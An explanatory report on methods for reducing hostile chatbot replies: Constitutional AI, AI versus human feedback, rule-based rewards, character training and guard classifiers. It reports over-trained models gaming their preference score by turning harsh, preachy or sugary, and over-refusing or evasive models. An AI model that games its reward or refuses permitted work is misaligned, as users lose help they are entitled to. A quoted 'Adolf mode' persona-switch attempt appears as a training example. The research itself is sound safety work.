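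Suppose reply A is the calm sentence about the medium and reply B is the insult about reading the form. The feedback model gives A a probability of 0.51 and B a probability of 0.09, with the rest going to other continuations. Rescaled to sum to 1, the two probabilities become 0.85 and 0.15. These are soft targets because they show how strongly the feedback model favours A. Hard targets of 1 and 0 would show only that it favours A.

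The gap between the preference model's scores for the two replies implies a probability P that A is better, by the same formula that connects scores to human choices. If p is the soft target for A, the preference model's loss on this pair is

L = −[p × log P + (1 − p) × log(1 − P)]

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this cross-entropy loss for the same procedure. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is P − p, so the loss is lowest when P equals p. For the calm reply, this means a score ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73 points, above the insult's. If the gap grows beyond that, training reduces it. With a hard target of p = 1, the loss becomes −log P, which Askell and colleagues used. This loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training always pushes the preference model's scores further apart.

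The preference model also has to score helpfulness, or it would reward the most harmless reply however useless it was. Bai and colleagues therefore mixed the AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The human comparisons made up more than 40% of the total, though no human labelled harm for this preference model.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model from the supervised stage on about 1.28 million prompts, most of them written by a language model. Insults receive low scores, so the model learns to produce them less often. Starting from the supervised model saves time, because a model that hardly ever answered abuse calmly would produce few calm replies to reward.

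With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the full reward is

reward = r − λ × D_KL

Here D_KL measures how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved from where they started, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In their earlier work on human feedback, Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and reported that D_KL was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. They kept the same settings for Constitutional AI. In the invented example, the calm reply beats the insult by 1.73 points, so the penalty would hardly slow the improvement, and it would do little to stop the model from going too far.

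In a variant of this stage, the feedback model reasons step by step before choosing a reply. The researchers gave it worked examples, one of which involves something close to a hostile response. In that example, a user tries to switch on an "Adolf mode". One candidate reply adopts the persona in capital letters and promises to be ruthless and aggressive, and the other calmly refuses to change. The example's reasoning leads to the refusal. The example addresses personas, one of the likely causes of hostile responses.

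Constitutional AI relies on a language model to judge harm well. To test this ability, Bai and colleagues gave models 438 pairs of replies designed to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger models chose the better reply more often, and step-by-step reasoning helped them considerably. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters (weights) would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Models in late 2026 are far more capable, so the quality of the judge is probably a smaller obstacle than it was in 2022.

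### How the trained models compared

The researchers trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. These choices were used to calculate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models.

The supervised stage alone produced a model that was more harmless than the one trained only to be helpful, but less harmless than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning, the constitutional model was significantly more harmless than all three, and less harmful than the human-feedback models at a given level of helpfulness. Step-by-step reasoning made it slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

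Constitutional AI's advantage over human labels is less clear than it looks. For these tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The model trained on human labels had learned from older judgements, which were collected without that instruction and probably rewarded evasive replies. It therefore lost some comparisons for being evasive rather than harmful. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is also why its harmlessness score declined late in training.

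A second measure was less prone to this problem. Crowdworkers had rated from 0 to 4 how well they succeeded in provoking a model, and the researchers trained a language model to predict those ratings. They used it to score 256 replies to each of 64 red-team prompts. By this measure, the model trained on human labels became steadily less harmful during training, as the constitutional models did.

The constitutional model had also gone through the critique-and-revision stage first, so it differed from the comparison model in more than the source of its labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that the experiment did not directly compare human with AI feedback. The experiment shows that a developer can train a fairly harmless assistant without human labels for harm, but not that AI labels are better than human ones.

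Success at 52 billion parameters also does not guarantee success with small models. Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* describes an attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model in which harmlessness improved, but helpfulness fell and the final model collapsed.

The drop in evasiveness was easier to see. Bai and colleagues found that the constitutional model was "virtually never evasive". When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the model trained on human labels refused to answer, while the constitutional model objected to the wording and then discussed affordable housing and support services. An assistant that behaves this way with an abusive customer could keep working on their order.

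However, Bai and colleagues measured harmlessness in general, which covers help with crimes, dangerous advice and prejudice as well as insults, and gave no separate figure for hostile responses. A model could gain many Elo points by refusing to explain how to make anthrax while remaining just as rude to its users. The training probably reduced hostility too, because the principles opposed toxic and offensive replies and some red-teamers tried to provoke toxic language. But Bai and colleagues mentioned "writing style, tone, or personality" only under future directions, as things they expected the same methods could change.

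### When training made replies harsh or sugary

Bai and colleagues report changes in tone mostly as a side effect of training. When they trained the assistant too long against the preference model, it could become "overly harsh" towards people who made harmful requests. It could also add stock reassurance to most of its answers to red-team prompts. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, one over-trained model condemned terrorism at length and then ended with "You are valid, valued, and cared for."

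"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes the harsh replies and stock reassurances of overtrained models as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A preference score is an imperfect measure of a reply's quality. If a comforting sentence raises the score even slightly whatever the question, reinforcement learning will tend to add it everywhere. The preference model scores one conversation at a time, so it cannot penalise a sentence for appearing in thousands of other conversations. Harshness could develop similarly. A judge model asked which of two replies to a racist question is "more ethical and moral" may well choose the sterner one, and repeatedly rewarding sternness can teach the model being trained to scold instead of simply objecting.

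This is a danger when the aim is to reduce hostility, because a scolding can belittle the user as much as sarcasm does. The model could stop mocking the customer's reading and start lecturing the customer about calling others useless. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution*, a later post about the principles behind its product, that models trained this way sometimes became "judgmental or annoying".

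Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. One was to rewrite some of the principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive replies. Three of the 16 principles in the reinforcement learning stage contain such a warning. One includes an instruction for the feedback model to avoid replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". This remedy takes only one sentence and a new training run.

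They also averaged over principles by drawing one at random for each comparison instead of using the same one throughout. Suppose one reply calmly explains the order and the other says "Calling anyone useless is unacceptable." Under a principle about moral awareness, the calm reply might have a 30% probability of being judged better, while under one that warns against condescension it has 80%. If both principles come up equally often for such pairs, the loss is lowest at the average, 55%, and the calm reply scores slightly higher. This averaging keeps any single principle from pushing the model to that principle's extreme.

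The last remedy was to make the targets less confident. Without step-by-step reasoning, soft targets worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so that a reply given an 80% chance of being the better one was in fact better about 80% of the time. Reasoning spoiled this calibration because the feedback model had usually settled on one reply by the end, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The trained assistant then gave more extreme replies. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used 40–60% for the main results.

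The loss formula explains why clamping has such a strong effect. The table gives the score gap that minimizes the loss on a single pair.

| Feedback model's probability for the better reply | Gap without clamping | Gap with 20–80% | Gap with 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the narrow range, a near-certain judgement counts for only about twice as much as a hesitant one, instead of 23 times as much. This weakens the incentive for extreme replies during reinforcement learning, but it also discards information about severity. As long as the feedback model is at least 60% sure which reply is better, the preference model gets the same target whether the worse reply tells a student to die or is slightly curt. A developer worried about rare but vicious replies might prefer a wider range or give the worst cases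 extra weight in training.

The evidence for these remedies is weak. Bai and colleagues say the remedies seemed to improve replies "qualitatively", but do not report how often replies were harsh before and after. Their published samples suggest that some harshness remained. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", the version trained with reasoning called the stereotypes in the question "incredibly offensive" and encouraged the user to seek therapy if they struggled with these issues. The objection to the stereotypes is fair, but the advice about therapy is condescending, and a user who asked out of ignorance could reasonably take it as an insult.

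## What has later work on AI feedback and written principles found?

The first Constitutional AI models differed in several ways from the models trained on human labels, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Later studies tested that directly. Others varied the principles, and a few trained models specifically for tone instead of harmlessness in general.

### AI labels against human labels

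In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google directly compared training on human feedback with training on AI feedback. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a small language model, PaLM 2 XS, one with a preference model that learned from human comparisons of replies and the other with a preference model that learned from comparisons made by a larger model, PaLM 2 L. Human raters then compared the replies of each trained copy with those of the starting model.

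In helpful conversation, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 63% of the time, and the model trained on human labels to the starting model 64% of the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 71% and 73%. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each about equally often on both tasks.

On harm, the raters marked each reply separately as harmless or harmful. The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. One likely reason the AI labels led to better results is that the human labels were poor. They came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, where crowdworkers and researchers had agreed on only about 63% of a sample. PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on harm at most 72% of the time, and the crowdworker may have been wrong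 in some of the disagreements. The 88% may also overstate how good the model's replies were, because a stock refusal counts as harmless under this measure.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. A model's choice can depend on which reply comes first, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. On summaries, the largest AI labeller agreed with people 78% of the time and the smallest 63%. In the set-up they tried, mixing human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

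They also tried dropping the preference model. A language model rates each reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives to each number:

s = Σ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10

The training program then rescales s to lie between −1 and 1. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries 60% of the time over those from the usual method with a labeller of the same size. One explanation is that a preference model becomes outdated, because it learns from replies the main model wrote before training, and the main model's replies change as training proceeds.

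*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also concludes that AI labels can match human ones on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. It treats AI labels as a substitute for human judgement and examines how bias in those labels affects what the trained model learns. This bias is the main worry for hostile responses. Some people in a crowd of annotators will notice that "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me" is an insult, but a single AI labeller that misses it will probably miss similar insults in thousands of comparisons.

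### One broad principle or many specific ones

Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores. Kundu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, went much further in 2023, reducing the constitution to roughly one idea, "do what's best for humanity". They wrote nine versions of it, such as a question about which reply someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer, and none mentions insults, toxicity or manners.

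Kundu and colleagues compared this constitution with a set of specific principles on five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The specific principles produced a slightly better preference model for those traits. The preference model based on the broad principles came close on several traits but did poorly on a model's insistence on its own identity, choosing the better answer only about 60% of the time. They suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity.

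On these traits, the broad constitution seemed to work only with a preference model of 175 billion parameters, not with one of 52 billion. Smaller models still learned from the constitution to recognise ordinary harmful replies fairly well. The largest model recognised them better than a preference model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm.

The researchers then used the broad preference model to train assistants. When they added human comparisons of helpfulness, the assistant became about as helpful as a regular constitutional model and nearly as harmless. Without those comparisons, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps and began referring people to "trusted human experts". It would not insult the customer with the wrong order, but it might not help them either.

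This is fairly good evidence that a developer doesn't need to list every kind of harm, since crowdworkers were trying to provoke toxic language among other things. It is weaker evidence about belittling, which few people would think of as a question of humanity's interests. Kundu and colleagues conclude that detailed principles give finer control over particular harms. They also warn that the model has to interpret a broad principle, and that its interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law article, adds that such a bias can be hard to detect before release. This problem especially affects politeness, because a remark that sounds frank in one country can sound insulting in another.

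Of the 58 principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, two explicitly addressed hostility. One was to choose the reply that is "least threatening or aggressive", and the other was to choose the one that is "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". Both were inspired by DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. If a program drew all 58 equally often, these two would guide about one judgement in 29. Anthropic reported, without giving figures, that a broad principle against toxic, racist or violent replies had worked "remarkably well", whereas much longer and more specific ones tended to generalise worse. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to cut the 58 principles to 15 for training, one of which is labelled "Non-Aggression".

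### Principles written by the public

In all of this work, a few researchers at one company chose the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write them instead. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive entries, 275 statements remained.

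To choose among them, the researchers grouped participants by how they voted, which produced two opinion groups, and calculated a "group-aware consensus" for each statement:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Multiplying the two shares protects the smaller group. If 95% of group A and 50% of group B support a statement, it scores only 0.48, even if group A is so large that most participants support it. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and narrowly fail. The researchers reworded the statements that passed as instructions for comparing replies, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

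They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's 58. The constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Crowdworkers found the two models equally helpful. On harmlessness, Anthropic's version led by 22 Elo points, so it would win about 53% of comparisons, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

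The public model also sounded less polite and deferential when it answered controversial questions. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because Anthropic's list had repeated warnings against condescending, accusatory or overreactive replies, while the public's list put less emphasis on avoiding them. The public had asked for friendliness and respect, so if the explanation is right, general requests for politeness don't fully replace warnings against specific faults. Participants may not have known that constitutional training can make a model preachy, which Anthropic had learned by trying it.

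This evidence about tone is informal. The researchers read replies to prompts they had designed to bring out differences, and did not report how often replies were impolite. The public model was warmer in some of their examples. When a user complained about a shopper with too many items in the quick checkout line, the public model suggested giving people "the benefit of the doubt", while the other model declined to make negative judgements about someone's shopping.

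### Adding small checks to the reward

A judge in Constitutional AI receives a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" and has to work out what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, took the opposite approach at OpenAI. They broke the desired behaviour into small statements that are either true or false of a reply. Three of the statements concern hostility:

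- The reply contains judgmental language about the user's request or values, such as "That request is reprehensible."
- The reply is insulting, as in "That's a stupid question."
- The reply is threatening, as in "You will regret this."

A language model called the grader reads the conversation and gives the probability that each statement is true. The training program multiplies each probability φ by a weight w and adds the results to the score from an ordinary preference model, which has learned only about helpfulness:

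total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

With invented numbers, the weights for the angry customer could be −1.5 for insulting language and −1 for judgmental language.

| | "The form lists a medium, so the warehouse sent a medium." | "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me." |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Probability of insulting language | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Probability of judgmental language | 0.05 | 0.70 |
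| Total reward | 0.92 | −0.85 |

On helpfulness alone the insult would have won. The two checks reverse the order, and reinforcement learning then makes the calm reply more likely.

The researchers don't have to guess the weights. They generate several replies to each prompt with known faults, such as a refusal with a judgmental remark added, and rank them by the rules. For each pair, the loss is

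L = max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better)

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. In the example, the preference score alone gives a loss of 1.2, and the weighted total gives a loss of 0. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights.

A faulty rule is quicker to find and correct than faulty human labels, which is an advantage when a policy changes. Mu and colleagues' first model, trained with human labels, refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had rated too few examples of unnecessary refusals, so the preference model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. They discovered the error only after the whole training run.

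Researchers on the team, who didn't know which model had written which reply, then judged three large models:

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance on these measures of what the model agrees to do, but the result for manner was less favourable. Mu and colleagues checked whether medium-sized models refused requests they should refuse in the ideal style, with a short apology and no judgmental, insulting or otherwise unwanted language. The model trained for helpfulness alone never did, while the model trained with rule-based rewards did so 76.7% of the time and the model trained with human labels 93.8% of the time.

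For the human labels, annotators rated four replies to each of several thousand prompts, while the rules needed only 518 labelled replies. When the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 replies too, only 1.2% of refusals had the ideal style. So rules seem much better for a developer with few labels, though a large and careful labelling effort can still beat them. These percentages are not hostility rates, because a refusal also fails if it lacks an apology or adds an unnecessary sentence.

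The grader's accuracy was 99.2% for insults, 99.6% for threats and 91.2% for judgmental language. The first two figures may be high because the test contained few insults or threats. The smallest grader scored about 2% on insults and 3% on threats, which is what a grader that always answered "yes" would score if insults and threats each appeared in only 2–3% of the test replies. On such a test, a grader that always answered "no" would be right about 97% of the time. The figures therefore don't establish how many real insults the grader would catch, especially implied ones.

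Mu and colleagues checked for insults and threats only in replies to requests that the model should refuse. A complaint about a wrong order is a request the model should help with, so their reward would have checked the reply for judgmental language but not for insults or threats. Extending those two checks to ordinary replies would be simple.

The use of written principles to guide AI feedback has since spread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the statistical review, describes rewards based on written rubrics as a newer use of AI feedback, for tasks where no program can check the answer. Training a model to avoid a hostile tone is such a task.

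### Training a whole character

Character training gives the model a consistent personality, which should shape its tone, rather than penalising particular faults as these checks do. AI companies had used it for some time without publishing the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small open-weight models to take on 11 personas, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malevolent one.

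Each persona has a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one, for instance, permits gentle teasing "provided it remains respectful". In the first stage of training, a larger teacher model receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student model answers the same prompts without it. The training program then makes the teacher's answers more likely and the student's own answers less likely, using direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate preference model. For each pair, its basic loss is

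L = −log σ(β × (g_teacher − g_student))

Here g is the increase in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds. The loss falls as g for the teacher's answer rises relative to g for the student's.

In the second stage, the student generates 10,000 answers to requests about itself, such as a request for a biography covering its character and values. It also generates 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. All of this text is written in character. The researchers then fine-tune the student on it, aiming to fill in details of the character that ten sentences can't cover.

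To find out how the constitutions had changed the models, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such replies, covering about 150 traits, they calculated an Elo score for each trait. The loving constitution made models choose arrogance and similar traits less often, and the malevolent one made them more argumentative. The three models also became more alike, with the average correlation between their trait rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87 under the loving constitution.

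The researchers then tested whether the character would hold when they added instructions, such as one to ignore any role-play and answer in a way "true to your real identity". Models given their persona only by a written prompt often reverted to the standard assistant's voice, while trained models kept the persona best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary voice, and the trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". The first two rows below show how well a classifier recognised the intended persona in the continuation (F1 score, maximum 1). The last two show how often a judge found the fully trained model more coherent than a model given its persona by prompting or by activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it writes.

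| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, first stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

This suggests that training makes a chatbot's kindness more robust than writing "be kind" in its instructions does. It doesn't show that the loving model stays kind when a user abuses it, because the instructions to break character were not insults, and the ordinary first replies presumably gave the model no hostile tone to copy. The evaluation is also partly circular, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge, because the model that judged traits and coherence had also been the teacher.

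The same training process works just as well for making a model hostile when it uses a different set of sentences. Asked whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the sarcastic version of Llama began its answer, "Another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research, no doubt."

Maiya and colleagues report that only the malevolent persona notably reduced general ability. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona. The other two models showed no such drop, and Qwen improved on a different test, so the effect could be specific to Qwen.

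### Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

The companies' own documents have also moved from lists towards descriptions of a character. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier principles with a much longer constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives the text's length as over 35,000 tokens. A user had already extracted an earlier version from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used it in training.

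The constitution is written to Claude and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", because Anthropic expects Claude, having learned from human text, to draw on human concepts in its reasoning. The 2023 list, by contrast, had a judge pick the less insulting of two replies and gave no reasons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, mentions that the document is used in training for synthetic data and for ranking responses, which resemble the two stages of the original method. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic's researchers also tested training on documents about the constitution. The company calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. The constitution does not cover some specialised models.

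OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the "chain of command", under which models follow the Spec together with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI presents this as an alternative to having models use their own judgement to pursue the good of humanity, a goal close to the principle that Kundu and colleagues tested. A developer who wants a sarcastic bartender can presumably have one, within limits, so some rude responses would result from following instructions, not from a failure of training.

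OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Of these, care and human agency are the most relevant to how a model treats the person it is talking to. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. An earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, described a set of difficult prompts for testing how well models follow each principle.

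Relying on a model's judgement is more plausible now than in 2023, when a broad principle worked well only in the largest model that Kundu and colleagues tried. But specific wording may also have controlled tone. The public's constitution put less emphasis on avoiding condescension, and the model that Huang and colleagues trained on it was less polite. A developer who removes detailed style rules would be wise to count condescending replies before and after.

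## How can a supervisor model block, choose or steer replies?

Training makes rude drafts rarer, but a trained model can still write one. A supervisor model can block a bad draft, pick the best of several drafts, or shift the main model's word probabilities as it writes.

### Gates with fixed categories

A gate scores a draft reply for hostility and compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the draft "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me" scores 0.8, the program discards it and sends a stock reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that."

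Llama Guard, one of the best-known gates, is a language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta fine-tuned on about 10,500 prompts and replies (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Meta's red team had labelled these as safe or as belonging to one of six categories of harm. The model receives the list of categories, the conversation and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. Its answer starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word gives the score. On replies from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.953 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms across all thresholds (maximum 1), against 0.699 for Perspective. The comparison favoured Llama Guard because the test used its categories.

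Llama Guard's hate category covers only hate based on a characteristic such as race, religion or disability, and Llama Guard 4, a later version with 14 categories, keeps that restriction. The remark about reading the form fits none of the 14, but Gemini's "Please die" should fit the one that covers encouraging suicide. A shop that installed Llama Guard 4 with its standard categories would therefore have some protection against the most vicious replies but almost none against everyday belittling.

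Llama Guard 4 makes many errors even within the categories it covers. It catches 69% of unsafe English replies and flags 11% of safe ones, according to Meta's figures as reported by NVIDIA, which hosts the model. Meta's test presumably contains many borderline cases, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary shop conversations may be much lower.

Other developers have included insults. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) has a harassment category for "malicious, intimidating, bullying, or abusive content targeting another individual". The guard answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a reply breaks a rule, and its score is

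s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.15, the score is 0.8. Developers can set a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) puts insults, threats and harassment under "unethical acts", together with discrimination and defamation. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for content whose harm depends on the setting. The Qwen team found such content by training a stricter and a more lenient version of the guard and collecting the examples that the two versions labelled differently. Because acceptable tone varies between services, a school's tutoring service could block controversial replies while a comedy chatbot let them through.

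The Qwen team also ran several guards on the same seven sets of labelled replies. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Guard | Category for an insult to the customer | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | None, unless it concerns a protected characteristic | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | Harassment | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | Unethical acts | 83.7 |

Qwen3Guard's average is somewhat inflated, because the team counted the better of its strict and lenient settings on each test set. The tests also cover harm in general, so a guard could do well on them while missing most sarcasm. Developers built most of today's gates to stop dangerous content such as instructions for weapons or crimes, although Facebook's researchers were already testing gates for offensive chatbot replies in 2020.

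### Gates that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns the developer's policy indirectly, from examples that people have labeled according to it, so changing the policy requires new labels and a new training run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that instead receive the policy at inference time, along with the content to judge. They reason step by step before giving a verdict, and the developer can read the reasoning.

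For the shop, the policy might read: "Flag any reply that insults, threatens, belittles or mocks the customer, openly or by implication. Do not flag a reply that only corrects a mistake." The remark about learning to read should then fail, and "The form lists a medium, so the warehouse sent a medium" should pass. If the guard starts flagging curt replies, the shop can quickly add a sentence about curtness to the policy.

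Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to judge only by the categories in its context, so developers can add their own. During training, they sometimes removed the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". On a moderation test built around OpenAI's categories, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's plus two to four examples for each. A shop could therefore add "insults the user" to the list, but this small gain on a general test doesn't show how well the guard would catch implied insults.

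OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the accuracy of two models that can act as a gate by reasoning from a policy. The larger model got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. These scores understate how accurately the models judge individual policies, because each case came with several policies and a model had to judge all of them correctly to get any credit. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would pass only 48% of such cases.

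OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than its reasoning tool, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, the internal version of the tool has used as much as 16% of total compute. To save time and computing power, OpenAI has small, fast classifiers select the content that needs a closer look. It also sometimes runs the check after the user has received the reply, but this works poorly for insults, which do harm as soon as the user reads them.

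### Turning a constitution into a gate

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trains a dedicated classifier while keeping the convenience of a written policy. The method starts with a constitution that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model writes user messages across all the categories, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Other prompts produce paraphrases and translations, so that the classifier doesn't learn only one phrasing or language. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection. To change the classifier, they edit the constitution, generate new data and train again.

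A constitution for the shop could restrict mocking a customer's intelligence and permit correcting the customer, refusing a refund or translating an insult on request. The generating model would write angry messages about wrong orders and two replies to each, one mocking the customer and one plainly correcting them. Harmless examples that resemble restricted ones, like these corrections, seem to keep false alarms down. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier of this type for user messages, 47.9% of the 1.26 million training records are harmless text close to a restricted category, 35.0% are harmful, and the rest are ordinary.

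Anthropic's gate scores a reply at every token. If y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens that the complete reply will be harmful, the training loss is

L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_k), for k from 1 to T

BCE is the cross-entropy loss that also trains Constitutional AI's preference model, here with y as the target. T is the length of the reply, and L_next is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. Because the sum includes every partial reply, the classifier learns to recognise problems early in a reply. At inference time, the program stops the reply as soon as the classifier's score passes the threshold.

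The 2025 version raised the share of refused requests on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation for each reply. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to about 19 extra refusals. Sharma and colleagues considered both increases small enough for practical use. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), instead describes them as having limited the system's use in products.

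The newer system works in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal signals, screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier judges only what the probe flags. If the stronger classifier uses a quarter as much computation as writing the reply and checks 4% of exchanges, it adds 1% to computation on average. The probe can have a fairly high rate of false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the full system adds about 1% to computation and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic.

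That is still about 500 needless refusals per million harmless queries. The figure is also for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which seldom come up in customer service. Annoyed customers and blunt corrections are very common there, so a gate for hostility would face many more borderline cases and probably raise more false alarms.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

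When a gate rejects the only draft, no useful reply is left to send. A supervisor can avoid this by having the main model write several drafts, scoring each with a preference model or a judge, and sending the best-scoring one. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow combined this selection method with training.

In a heated exchange where half of all drafts are hostile, the chance that four independent drafts are all hostile is

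0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6%. The customer would then get a civil reply 94% of the time, provided the scorer recognises one. That isn't guaranteed. In the invented example of rule-based rewards, a preference model concerned only with helpfulness scored the insult above the calm correction, so it would have chosen the insult.

The 6% is also too optimistic because the drafts share a context. The program samples each draft separately, but the chance of hostility varies between conversations, and 50% is only the average. Suppose drafts are hostile 90% of the time in half of the heated conversations and 10% of the time in the other half. A hostile draft then suggests that the conversation belongs to the more hostile half, and that the next draft will be hostile too.

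| Number of drafts | All hostile if the chance is 50% everywhere | All hostile if it is 90% in half of conversations and 10% in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 9% |

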